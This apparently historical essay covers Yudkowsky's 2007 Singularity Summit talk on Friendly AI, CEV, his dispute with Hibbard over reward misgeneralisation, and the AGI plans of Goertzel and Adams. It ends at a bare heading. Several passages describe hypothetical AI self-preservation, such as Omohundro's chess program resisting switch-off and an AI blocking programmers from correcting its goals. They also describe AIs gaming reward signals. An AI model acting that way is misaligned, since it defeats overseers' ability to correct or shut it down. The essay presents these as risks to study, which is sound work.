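# Yudkowsky's "The Challenge of Friendly AI" and the AGI builders at the 2007 Singularity Summit

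## The 2007 summit, its speakers and the surviving record

The 2007 Singularity Summit was a public conference held on 8 and 9 September at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco, under the theme "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity". The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence organised it. The institute, a Californian nonprofit for the study of safe advanced AI, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke late in the programme on "The Challenge of Friendly AI". Three other speakers, Ben Goertzel, Peter Voss and Sam Adams, had their own ideas about how to build a machine with the general abilities of a human.

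An attendee's blog post, *Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), reports no consensus at the summit on what a singularity is, when one might come, or whether it would help people or destroy them. Corwin (2007), in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, did find that people roughly used the word to mean the time when an AI overtakes human intelligence in some way that plainly matters.

The institute wanted a big audience. In the invitation, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, Emerson (2007) set the ticket price at $50, including two lunches, and named 17 speakers. The final programme added the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Attendance is uncertain. The day before the summit, Abate (2007), in *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, expected more than 700 people. Bailey (2007), who covered the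 event for Reason magazine in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put the crowd at about 600. Omohundro (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, put it at about 1,000, with more than 40 media outlets. Omohundro spoke at the summit and sat on the institute's advisory board, so Bailey is the more detached witness, but neither explains how he reached his figure.

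### Yudkowsky and the builders

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn and reason across the same range of tasks as humans. Almost everything people called AI in 2007 was "narrow", meaning software for one task. Corwin's examples are household and military robots, which do useful work but cannot learn a new skill.

Yudkowsky's subject was the goals such a machine would have. He uses the term "Friendly AI" both for an AI whose goals are benevolent by design and stay so as it improves itself, and for the study of how to build one. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had already described the design features he thought a benevolent AI would need. The harder requirement is that the goals stay benevolent, and another speaker on the programme criticised it. Hughes (2007), in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, called Friendly AI a good project but argued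 that motivations can drift and that computers will be able to edit their own moral intuitions.

Goertzel had founded the company Novamente, which was working on AI "babies" and pets for virtual worlds. He was also the Singularity Institute's director of research, so the disagreement over how to proceed ran through the institute as well as around it. Voss was founder and chief executive of a start-up, Adaptive Artificial Intelligence. Adams was a distinguished engineer in IBM's research division and had led its Joshua Blue project, an attempt at a system with the abilities of a three-year-old. "The builders" is a convenient label for these three, and it implies nothing about whether they agreed on safety. (Omohundro's company was also working on a self-improving system, but he told the audience that he would not go into its specifics.)

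### "Three Major Schools of Thought"

Yudkowsky spoke twice. In his first talk, "Introducing the 'Singularity': Three Major Schools of Thought", on Saturday morning, he tried to separate ideas that people were grouping under one word. In the essay version, which MIRI (2007) published on its blog the same month, he gives each school a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The Accelerating Change school, whose best-known advocate is Kurzweil, starts from the observation that advances in technology speed up further advances. On this view, the coming decades will bring more change than the past ones did, though people expect about the same amount. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can date developments such as the arrival of AI fairly precisely.

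The Event Horizon school comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Its core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind, weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all. The argument is that you would need to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move, and you would likewise need to be as intelligent as a superhuman mind to predict anything it does.

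Yudkowsky put himself in the remaining school, the Intelligence Explosion, along with the statistician I. J. Good. Good's argument dates from 1965, and Slashdot's *Smarter-than-Human Intelligence & The Singularity Summit* (2007) reprinted it that weekend. Good defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. He concluded that the first ultra-intelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Yudkowsky evidently quoted the passage on stage, because Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) refers to him quoting it.

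In the essay, this school's core claim is only that a feedback loop exists, in which intelligence produces technology that raises intelligence. The loop need not involve AI. For example, people with brain-computer interfaces could use their improved brains to design the next generation of interfaces. The strong claim is that the loop runs away, which Yudkowsky compares to a supercritical nuclear chain reaction, where each fission sets off, on average, more than one further fission. He supposes that each improvement in intelligence likewise sets off more than one further improvement of similar size.

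The outcome then depends on that average, *k*. One improvement leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*² more, and so on. With *k* = 0.9, the process dies out after a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 improvements, counting the original one. With *k* = 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117, and the rounds keep growing until they reach some physical limit. So a small difference in how hard each next improvement is to find determines whether the gains stay modest or explode. The core claim can be true with *k* below 1, but the strong claim can't, and the essay offers no measurement to support its assertion that *k* exceeds 1.

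A runaway process could in principle be slow, if each round took decades. Yudkowsky addressed speed with a thought experiment. Computer hardware switches far faster than neurons fire, so he imagined a mind that ran a million times faster than a human brain. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so this mind would do a year's worth of thinking in about 31 seconds, the figure Bailey reports from the talk. A century's worth would take it under 53 minutes. If its makers took a day to decide how to respond to some odd behaviour, it would have had the equivalent of more than 2,700 years to think.

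This is the intuition behind a "hard takeoff", an intelligence explosion so fast that people have little chance to correct or stop it. The example illustrates only speed, though. Someone would first have to write a mind that can run on such hardware, and faster thought would not speed up chemical reactions or building a factory.

Yudkowsky did not think hardware was what was missing. David Orban, who was blogging from the hall, reports in *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* (Orban, 2007) that Yudkowsky quoted Geordie Rose, of the quantum-computing company D-Wave, as saying that 1977 hardware with 2007 algorithms beats 2007 hardware with 1977 algorithms. In the questions afterwards, according to Orban, Yudkowsky said that a billion operations per second might be enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but that programming it on such a small machine would take another hundred years'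 worth of science. If he was right, computer speeds give poor warning of an intelligence explosion, since a software breakthrough could lower the hardware threshold at any time.

On Yudkowsky's account, the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Extending Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistor counts) to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim that such predictions are impossible. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because progress should leave the old curve once faster minds are doing the research.

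The separation mattered at the summit itself, where Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, pointed out that world output per year had grown at a steady 1.6 percent over the past century and that life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Kurzweil replied that his projections concerned information technology, and that output figures don't capture how much better the products have become. Their exchange was about Accelerating Change. Good's argument doesn't depend on a historical trend, so Norvig's figures hardly affect it.

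### Who spoke when, and with whom

Three sources help establish the order of the talks. Orban's blog gives clock times for the Saturday morning. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists the talks and the members of each panel, though out of order. A later index on a discussion forum, *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, appears to follow the running order.

| When | Talks, in order | Panel or session afterwards |
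|---|---|---|
| Saturday morning | Rodney Brooks (MIT roboticist); Yudkowsky, "Three Major Schools of Thought"; Barney Pell (head of the search company Powerset); Adams, "Superstition and Forgetfulness"; Wendell Wallach (writer on machine morality) | Pell, Wallach, Adams |
| Saturday afternoon, probably | Jamais Cascio (futurist); Omohundro; Voss, "Increased Intelligence, Improved Life" | Omohundro, Voss |
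| Saturday afternoon, probably | Neil Jacobstein (head of the AI company Teknowledge); Goertzel, "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity"; Paul Saffo (technology forecaster) | Jacobstein, Goertzel, Saffo |
| Sunday, probably | Norvig; J. Storrs Hall (author of a book on machine conscience); Peter Thiel (investor and the summit's host on stage); Charles Harper (Templeton Foundation) | Hall, Thiel, Harper |
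| Sunday | Jurvetson; Christine Peterson (co-founder of the Foresight Nanotech Institute); James Hughes (sociologist and bioethicist); Yudkowsky, "The Challenge of Friendly AI" | Peterson, Hughes, Yudkowsky, with Kurzweil |

Each builder sat on a different panel, none of which included Yudkowsky. After presenting "The Challenge of Friendly AI", Yudkowsky shared the stage with Peterson and Hughes. MIRI lists this session as a dialogue with Kurzweil, who joined by video link, but it may have been a panel followed by a separate conversation with Kurzweil. So no scheduled discussion brought together Yudkowsky's case and the builders' plans. An audience member could still have used one to challenge the other, but Bailey reports no such exchange.

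Two of the speakers seem to have misdated their own talks. Hughes's page dates his to Saturday, 8 September, but he seems to have spoken on Sunday. He opens by saying what a great conference it has been, mentions something he had not heard discussed "this weekend", and answers points from Jurvetson and Peterson, whose talks come just before his in the index. Omohundro dates his talk to Sunday the 9th, but Saturday is the better guess. The talk comes soon after the panel that closed the Saturday morning in the index, and his remark about Yudkowsky quoting Good fits a talk given a few hours after "Three Major Schools". The first day then most likely ended after Goertzel's panel, which would mean that all three builders had spoken before Yudkowsky gave his Friendly AI talk.

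The forum index mistakenly credits Wallach with "Superstition and Forgetfulness" and has no separate entry for Adams, as if two lines had run together. MIRI's list credits the talk to Adams, and Orban heard Adams explain both halves of the title at noon on Saturday. Wallach's talk was "The Road to Singularity".

### What survives

Much of the weekend survives, mostly as audio. By 25 September, IEET's *Jamais Argues for an Open Source Singularity* (2007) linked to audio of Cascio's talk. On 1 October Omohundro wrote that edited video would follow, and by the end of the month his site linked to the video of his talk. MIRI lists both a recording and a transcript for Yudkowsky's two talks, Goertzel's, Voss's and the session with Kurzweil, but only a transcript for Adams. The other panels, where speakers had to answer each other, have audio but no transcript.

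Volunteers did at least some of the transcribing. Omohundro thanks one of them, Drew Reynolds, and Hughes credits a group called the People's Database Project. Such transcripts are not always word for word. In the comments under the forum index, a volunteer working on a video of the philosopher Nick Bostrom mentions rewording it to almost a third of its length.

The surviving record also includes live blogs and press coverage. Orban's live blog has four parts, one for each half-day. *Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), a post by someone following from a distance, links to all four and complains of "so many apparently superficial opinions". Notes typed during a talk are bound to lose some of the argument, so the apparent superficiality may be due more to live-blogging than to the speakers.

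Accounts of the same remarks can agree closely. Bailey and Orban give nearly the same sentence from Yudkowsky about how the three schools support each other without requiring each other. But the accounts also contain errors. Corwin took Accelerating Change to be the idea that futurism is "linear", which is hard to reconcile with the essay, where linear thinking is the error that the school sets out to correct. Bailey reports Hughes as saying that the Storm worm, a piece of malicious software, infected more than 50 million computers. In the transcript, Hughes says it infected up to two million machines and gives 56 million as the number of infected messages at the peak. Figures and paraphrases that rest on one reporter therefore need some caution.

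MIRI's list marks an mp3 and a transcript for "The Challenge of Friendly AI", but the transcript has proved hard to find. One point in Bailey's article, about the values the ancient Greeks might have tried to give an AI, probably comes from this talk, though he does not say which of Yudkowsky's two talks he heard it in. Yudkowsky's essays from before and after the summit are far more detailed. They are good evidence of what he believed in September 2007, but weaker evidence of what he told the audience.

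## Yudkowsky's case for solving friendliness before building AGI

Most of what is known about the content of "The Challenge of Friendly AI" comes from two sentences by Bailey in Reason. Yudkowsky, he reports, asked the audience to imagine what values the ancient Greeks might have tried to give their AIs. Bailey then writes that such AIs would surely have vetoed our civilisation, which outlawed slavery and gave women rights. It is unclear whether Yudkowsky stated this conclusion in the talk or Bailey drew it himself, but it follows naturally from the example, and Yudkowsky had written about the same puzzle six months earlier.

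### The ancient Greeks' AI

Suppose the Greek engineers succeed in building an AI that understands their values, acts on them faithfully, and has enough power to stop anyone from overturning them. The engineers think slavery is proper, so the AI protects slavery and blocks the reformers who appear centuries later. The AI works as intended, but the Greeks have frozen their values as of the day they built it, and we would do the same if we copied ours. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) noted that people did not have to be very old to remember racially segregated buses, and asked whether we might also look like barbarians in a few years. His candidates for the next moral horror include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

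A list of rules wouldn't have saved the Greeks, because they would have written it themselves and they didn't know that slavery was wrong. In *Archimedes's Chronophone*, an essay from March 2007, Yudkowsky imagines a telephone to the ancient mathematician Archimedes that transmits the way of thinking behind a message instead of its words. If you tell Archimedes that women should have the vote, you are repeating what your culture admires in politics, so he hears what his own culture admires, rule by a virtuous tyrant. A clever argument for equality before the law becomes a clever argument for the privileges of wealthy male landowners, because you started from the conclusion you wanted. Only genuine doubts about your own era's beliefs reach him as doubts about his. The follow-up, *Chronophone Motivations*, explains that the puzzle is which ways of thinking work when you don't know the answer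 in advance. Neither essay is about AI, but anyone who chooses an AI's values has the same problem.

Rules also leave out some human values. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky illustrates this by writing human values as a sum, U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) and so on, with hundreds of terms for the hundreds of drives in human psychology, though he notes that human minds don't really run on utility functions. Programmers who try to transfer ten of these terms end up with rough copies, V₁ to V₁₀. An AI that maximises the sum of those ten copies will accept any loss in U₁₁ to U₂₄₅ for the smallest gain in its own total. If the list covers safety but not liberty, for example, the AI will keep people safe by locking them up. Yudkowsky doubts that even the ten would transfer properly. A commandment makes sense to a human student because teacher and student share an emotional psychology that neither notices, and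 an AI would not share it.

Yudkowsky proposed to allow for moral progress by giving the AI a procedure for working out values, which he illustrated with a man called Fred. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision but not his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to everyone. The AI predicts what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", had grown up further together and were closer to the people we wish we were. It acts where these wishes agree and leaves options open where they diverge. If the predictions become too chaotic, a young AI calls a programmer or shuts down rather than guess. The programmers don't have to get the procedure exactly right, because the AI also predicts which procedure people would prefer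 and can replace its own with that one.

CEV avoids the Greek veto only if better information and longer reflection tend to improve people's morals. If slaveholders who knew more and reflected longer would have come to agree with their slaves, the AI would let abolition happen. If they would have stayed firmly in favour of slavery, it might not. Yudkowsky thought extrapolation would seek out the good in human nature, but he added, "I'm not sure about this part", and warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

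### Why the theory has to come first

The Greek engineers at least got the AI they wanted, but Yudkowsky expected most careless projects to fail long before that point. Sullivan's mocking blog post, *Holy Cow! It's A Computer.!Get In The Car!*, reproduces a news paragraph that describes Yudkowsky's greatest fear, which is that a brilliant inventor creates a self-improving but amoral AI that turns hostile. The paragraph apparently comes from AP's *Techies Ponder Computers Smarter Than Us* (2007), a report on Saturday's session, so Yudkowsky probably made the remark before his Friendly AI talk on Sunday.

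The paraphrase fits his writings imperfectly. "Turns hostile" suggests that an AI comes to hate people, whereas the AIs in his examples never hate anyone and just pursue goals that leave people out. He also didn't think disaster required brilliance. In 2004 he argued that Moore's law keeps lowering the skill needed to stumble on a self-improving design by trial and error, while extra computing power doesn't help anyone make an AI friendly. And in the draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the greatest danger of AI is instead that people conclude too early that they understand it.

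Yudkowsky's full argument in his writings starts from the variety of possible minds. In the 2001 text *Creating Friendly AI*, he analysed how an AI's psychology would probably differ from a human's and how far its designers could control the differences. Humans vary within a narrow range because they have much the same drives. An AI would have whatever drives its designers put in or their methods happened to produce.

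Yudkowsky argues that intelligence alone would not make an AI benevolent. In the 2004 essay, he recalls thinking at sixteen that making a Friendly AI only required building a really powerful self-improving system and sending it on its way. He didn't admit that there was a problem until he was twenty. In one of his later examples, someone trains an AI to make humans smile, but it acquires a goal that tiny smiley faces satisfy and uses all its intelligence to cover the solar system with them.

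Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to rewrite itself could correct such a goal but wouldn't. An AI that maximises expected utility judges every change, including a change to its utility function, by the utility function it has now. A change to that function almost always looks bad, because the altered AI would stop working towards the present goal. He has illustrated this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. By the same reasoning, an AI would protect bad goals as well as good ones, and it would have a motive to keep its programmers from interfering. Hughes's warning at the summit that motivations can drift is compatible with this argument, which covers only systems that modify themselves precisely. Yudkowsky listed random self-modification, such as directed evolution, among the ways to wipe out humanity.

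If the AI won't correct its goal and won't let anyone else do so, the programmers have to get the essentials right before it becomes powerful. How long they would have depends on how fast the AI could act. In one scenario in the 2006 draft, they would have about a week. A very fast mind learns to predict how proteins fold, has suitable molecules delivered by courier, and builds simple protein machinery that leads to better tools. This partly answers the objection that quick thinking doesn't speed up chemistry, since the plan needs only a few rounds of it. But the scenario is speculation, as Yudkowsky admits. The claim that there is no second chance is also much weaker if an AI gains power slowly enough to make visible mistakes on the way.

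Yudkowsky wrote in late 2008, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, that testing wouldn't settle the matter either, because it can't guarantee what values an AI has. That leaves theoretical work, which he divided in 2004 into keeping a goal stable while the AI rewrites itself, choosing something nice for it to do, and specifying a goal that doesn't wipe out humanity by default. He considered stability relatively straightforward in theory and called the specification "the hard part". A team could solve the stability problem and still kill everyone by locking in a goal it had misunderstood. This emphasis on theory fits a remark he made in the questions after his Saturday talk at the summit. According to *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007*, he described AI's most important challenge as improving our understanding of how to think about thinking.

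### The dispute with Bill Hibbard

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a plan for safe superintelligence in 2001. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as an innate emotion that rewards them when people are happy. Yudkowsky quoted this plan in a 2006 draft and asked whether such machines would end up tiling the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

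The draft compares the plan to a famous story about the US Army, in which researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs and found that it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. (The story may be apocryphal, since Yudkowsky could not find a first-hand report.)

Hibbard protested that he had never proposed that kind of network, that a superintelligence would recognise humans far too well to be fooled by a smiley face, and that he had since changed his plan. Under the new plan, the machine keeps learning what happiness is, with human agreement as the reward. Yudkowsky (2006) replied on 6 June in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*. He saw no relevant difference in the new plan and argued that the problem affects supervised learning in general. A young AI has no power to tile the galaxy with smiley faces, so its trainers never get to mark that outcome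 as wrong. Once it has that power, the smiley faces far outweigh the trainers' frowns.

Hibbard (2006) replied on 15 June, quoting a longer version of Yudkowsky's argument, which depends on the difference between telling things apart and classifying them. Any superintelligence can tell a smile from a smiley face, but it may still put both in the category it is trying to fill. In Yudkowsky's example, the training data consist of three smiles marked "plus" and twelve other items (dogs, cats, boats and a car) marked "minus". The grown AI then meets 18 new items, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. The programmers want a plus for the two smiles only, but a rule that also gives the smiley faces a plus fits the training data equally well. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to label the new items, and the training labels logically exclude none of them. The AI's way of generalising determines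 which one it uses, and a bigger computer won't make that the one the programmers intended.

Hibbard answered that people already agree on most classifications, almost unanimously on what counts as "human", and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to agree too. He called Yudkowsky's scenario inconsistent because it requires a machine intelligent enough to rule the world but too stupid to distinguish a smiley face from a person. He also objected to arguing from one algorithm, because he considered reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, a type of problem that many algorithms can solve. He believed the human brain runs on one of them.

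The charge of inconsistency seems mistaken. A machine could know exactly what people mean by "human" and still pursue a reward that something else triggers. Yudkowsky's example for the new plan is a swarm of tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" in place of human agreement. This shows that the training data permit the bad generalisation, but not that a capable learner would be likely to make it, and people do learn each other's categories from limited examples. To settle the question, Yudkowsky or Hibbard would have needed to explain how such a learner generalises, and Hibbard himself said that the necessary algorithms were still unknown.

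Hibbard and Yudkowsky also had different standards of success. Hibbard thought nobody could prove an AI would stay friendly forever, so making it "more likely" was about the best anyone could do. He understood Yudkowsky to want a proof that a design would never violate certain constraints. Yudkowsky had no such design. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky said he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, except perhaps his rederivation of a standard result. He said some of its criticisms of other methods held up. His case in 2007 was therefore much stronger on how an AI could go wrong than on how to build a good one.

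### Omohundro's four drives

Omohundro reached a similar worry at the summit through economics. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) begins with the fact that anything a system does takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). He calls it a vulnerability if a system uses these resources for no benefit to itself. For example, someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley will drive round in circles. Someone with inconsistent beliefs about probabilities will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

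Evolution removes such flaws only in situations that arise. Omohundro described a bird that mistook its reflection in his car's bumper for a rival and flew at it every day for a month. He argued that a self-improving system would look for its flaws in advance and remove them. By his theorem, a system with no vulnerabilities must behave like the rational agent in economics textbooks. Such an agent has a utility function U, which scores possible outcomes, and probabilities P, which express its beliefs. It picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of P(outcome | *a*) × U(outcome) over all outcomes.

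Four drives then follow from almost any goal:

- Efficiency lets the system achieve more with the resources it has. It will shift resources between its parts until a little extra would help equally everywhere.
- Self-preservation matters because a system that no longer exists can't pursue its goal. It will also guard its utility function, for instance by locking copies away, since a future self with other goals would act badly by its present ones.
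- Acquisition brings in more matter, energy and space, which are useful for nearly everything.
- Creativity finds new ways to increase utility.

A chess program whose utility is the number of games it wins will resist anyone who tries to switch it off, even if its programmer never thought of that possibility. In the long run it will have reason to build a spaceship to reach the resources in space. This happens even though the programmer specified the goal correctly, unlike in the confusion between smiles and smiley faces. Omohundro added that these are only tendencies. A system with an explicit goal against one of them can override it, at some loss, and designers can limit resource use, though he expected the pressure to remain. His theorem describes a system that has removed every vulnerability, but a real one might stop earlier if finding the next flaw took more resources than the flaw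 wasted.

Omohundro thought that the drive for creativity could lead to music, love and poetry, but feared that the other three drives on their own would produce something like an "obsessive paranoid sociopath". He proposed choosing the utility function with great care, since a genie grants what we ask for and not what we want. He showed the audience a list of human values we might hope to build in, and said that people outside technology should help choose them. He offered Bhutan, which measures Gross National Happiness, as a model. Yudkowsky's objection to lists applies here too, perhaps more strongly, because a system with a drive to acquire resources will do so at the expense of whatever the list omits.

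### Yudkowsky's complaint about AGI researchers

If a theory of friendliness has to come first, then anyone building AGI without one is being reckless. Yudkowsky was fairly gentle about this in the 2006 draft. He wrote that, given the field's past, discussing even human-level AI in public took some daring, and that people were tempted to congratulate themselves and stop there.

He was harsher in 2008, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, though he began by criticising himself. In late 2002 he had realised that his 1997 AI proposals, so far as they were coherent, would have ended in catastrophe. He concluded that he had to stop and admit he didn't yet know how to build a safe AI. He complains that AGI researchers gain standing by having code, or by saying they will start writing it once they have funding, but lose standing by saying, "I'm not ready to write code." He challenges readers to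 name anyone else who intends to build an AGI, admits to lacking some necessary knowledge, and is working to acquire it.

He also thought that AGI researchers feared the wrong thing. They could easily picture a rival's success in the newspapers, or their own company running out of money, but not a mistake of their own that killed six billion people. He suspected that this misplaced fear lay behind the common objection that a project that delays to work on safety will lose to projects that don't care about it. He had once used that argument himself. He answered that a project's safety doesn't depend on how it compares with its rivals, so even the most careful project in the race can still kill everyone. He named no researchers, and he conceded that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking. The objection could also be correct even if the people who raise it fear the wrong thing.

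A commenter under the essay, apparently Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, raised two practical difficulties. The first was that someone who tries to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things. The second was that solving friendliness will probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a project that solves friendliness first is unlikely to win the race. Another reader replied that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know that the outcome is good, which is a fair answer to the second difficulty but doesn't address the first. The reader also conceded that thinking about how to build an AGI might yield insights into friendliness, and added that no meaningful science of AGI existed yet.

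## How Goertzel, Voss and Adams meant to build AGI, and where safety came in

Goertzel had long argued that a theory of friendliness needs a concrete design to work from. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) wrote that nobody knew how stable an AI's goals would be as it repeatedly rewrote itself. He thought researchers could explore the question seriously only once they had fairly intelligent, self-modifying systems to experiment on. If he was right, a theory of safety can't get very far until someone builds such systems.

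Bailey reports that most of the AI researchers at the summit rejected the idea that programmers could specify every detail of a mind in advance. One alternative was to copy the brain. Marcos Guillen's company Artificial Development was building a simulated cortex with 20 billion neurons and 20 trillion connections. But many of the researchers, including Adams and Goertzel, preferred to build a fairly simple learning system and teach it through experience, as one raises a child.

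### Adams and the three-year-old

Adams told the audience that computers could beat Garry Kasparov at chess, but none had the common sense of a six-year-old. His goal for the Joshua Blue project was a system that could pass a "Toddler Turing Test", a variation on Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's. He pointed out that toddlers already do many things that are very hard for traditional AI. He and his collaborators began by reading about developmental psychology and neuroscience. According to Bailey, the resulting system could learn about itself and its virtual environment.

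The work led Adams to the two ideas in the title of his talk, "Superstition and Forgetfulness". A learner can't understand something it meets for the first time, so it has to start by guessing at patterns. Adams called this superstition and, according to *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007*, described it as apparently the source of all knowledge. For example, a toddler who claps just before a lamp comes on may conclude that clapping turns on lamps. The guess is wrong, but a child who refused to guess before understanding electricity would never learn about switches either.

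The learner then has to forget its mistakes. The two accounts differ slightly on what it forgets. In Bailey's, it forgets false patterns, while in Orban's notes, it quickly discards most of its sensory input. A working system would probably need to do both.

Adams's best argument for rearing was precedent. Humans are the only known general intelligence, and all of them developed it through childhood, so he thought the only pathway was the one "we walked ourselves". The precedent shows that this route works but doesn't rule out others. Human childhood also relies on a brain that evolution had already shaped for learning, and Joshua Blue's designers had to supply whatever that brain contributes. They were also short of computing power. Adams planned to spend the next two years studying multicore processors, which nobody yet knew how to program well, because his algorithms needed them to run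 closer to real time.

Neither Bailey nor Orban reports Adams saying anything about safety. This is weak evidence about his views, because Orban's notes on the panel afterwards include only one answer, Pell's on whether robots should have rights.

### Novamente's pets and babies

Goertzel wanted to raise his AIs in online worlds such as Second Life, where people move around as animated characters. Chalk (2007) described the plan the week after the summit in *Virtual Worlds To Be Used As Artificial Intelligence Incubators*. Novamente's "cognition engine" would do the thinking, and the virtual world would provide a body. The company would start with pets that grew more intelligent as their owners played with them, and hoped to move on to talking parrots and babies. Goertzel said he already had "a pretty fully functioning animal brain", and Novamente planned to announce its first products in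 early October.

He had scientific and commercial reasons for starting there. Robots still had trouble moving around and seeing, so a simulated body in a simple world was much more practical. He also expected a strong market for intelligent pets, and players were already used to computer-controlled characters. If the pets sold, thousands of paying customers would be teaching his AI.

A human baby's intelligence levels off, but Goertzel's AI could in principle keep improving itself. Bailey worried that this might lead to a superintelligence with the emotional stability of a teenage boy that escaped from its virtual world onto the web. A virtual parrot is far from that, so the worry applies to the later stages of the plan, which Goertzel's writings describe better than his product announcements do.

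### Joy, growth and choice

Goertzel had thought about machine morality for years. His endorsement in the printed text of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) calls it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Goertzel (2002) wrote that when a narrow program is used for something immoral, the people who operate it are to blame. An AGI would have the autonomy that narrow programs lack, he argued, so its own morality would become a serious issue.

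In the 2004 essay, he looks for values that would still make sense after technology had changed the nature of life and mind, an event he calls a "transcension". He starts with happiness. Maximising happiness alone might produce a universe consisting of one endless wave of pleasure, so he adds growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. But an AI that cared only about happiness and growth would have good reason to replace humans, who are far from maximally happy, so he adds choice. He calls the result "Voluntary Joyous Growth".

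The three values can conflict, and Goertzel doesn't say how much weight an AI should give each. When two beings want incompatible things, the principle of choice favours the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall, so it gives nobody a veto. This does little to protect humans, since a superintelligence could probably produce more happiness and growth with their matter and energy than they do.

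Goertzel openly doubted that anyone could guarantee people the chance to go on living as they do now, and he cared more about leaving a legacy of joyous growth than about whether humanity lasted for millions of years. He also wrote that he would never act against his own species. He wanted to persuade most people that the risk was worth taking rather than go ahead against their will.

Goertzel thought a rule like "Be nice to humans" was too specific to last, because he expected abstract principles to survive repeated self-modification better than concrete ones. He reasoned that joy, growth and choice were attractors throughout the universe, meaning patterns that a system tends to settle into from many different starting points. He saw "humaneness", Yudkowsky's term for the qualities that people wish they had, as a messy network of human intuitions that a self-improving AI would probably shed.

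Yudkowsky's argument about Gandhi and the pill implies the opposite, that an AI will protect a messy goal as carefully as a neat one. Goertzel doesn't derive his own view, but only bets that experiments with simple self-modifying systems would prove him right. His intuition is more plausible for an AI that edits itself carelessly, because a complicated goal has more places where an error could occur.

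He had a moral objection as well. Most people think belief in God is a good part of human nature, so an AI built on humaneness might inherit the belief, which Goertzel considered harmful. Asking what wiser people would want doesn't help unless someone first decides what counts as wiser. Most people once approved of slavery, he points out, and he saw no institution capable of freeing humanity from its present delusions. This is close to the problem of the ancient Greeks' AI, and Goertzel's own principles don't escape it. He admits that they fit modern American culture better than most others. (Yudkowsky had complained that an earlier draft misrepresented his theory, so Goertzel aimed these criticisms at a similar position that he called "Humane AI".)

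Goertzel was also less worried than Omohundro about AIs that seize power. He thought an AI would probably lust for power only if a programmer deliberately built that in. Omohundro's chess program, which acquires resources to win more games, is a counterexample if Omohundro's theorem applies to real systems.

### How Goertzel planned to put the values in

Teachers would raise the baby AI by setting it an example and scolding it when it behaved badly. Unlike parents, they would also spend much of their time studying and modifying its "brain".

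The other half was the design of Novamente, in which many semi-autonomous agents work on a shared store of knowledge. Goertzel proposed to reward its concept-inventing processes for finding new patterns, which stands for growth, and for inventing concepts that produce positive feelings in the system, which stands for joy. He thought the design already contained choice, because each agent makes its own decisions within limits. This last step doesn't work very well, because an AI whose parts are free needn't respect the freedom of anyone outside it, just as an army that gives its officers a lot of discretion can still invade a neighbouring country.

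His plan did include a pause to decide whether to build self-modifying AGI. Researchers would first study AI below the human level, quickly but carefully, and present the results to the public. They would then choose between two options, both of which end with the instruction "Hope for the best!" If self-modifying AGI looked too dangerous, they would build a "Singularity Steward", an AI somewhat more intelligent than people that did not improve itself and kept anyone from developing catastrophic technology. If the risk looked acceptable compared with other dangers, they would build AGI as fast as possible and teach it their ethics.

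The strongest reason for this order is that waiting is also dangerous. Goertzel feared that humans, with their erratic and often self-destructive goals, would get molecular nanotechnology or radical genetic engineering first. But the plan requires a period when AIs are intelligent enough for researchers to learn from but too weak to do serious harm. Goertzel recognized the importance of this, and Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes him as saying that the key division was between people who think a hard takeoff is reasonably likely and those who expect true AI to arrive gradually. Even with a gradual approach, experiments on weak systems might mislead, and Goertzel conceded in 2004 that they would have limited value for predicting what would happen after a transcension.

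### A critic inside the Singularity Institute

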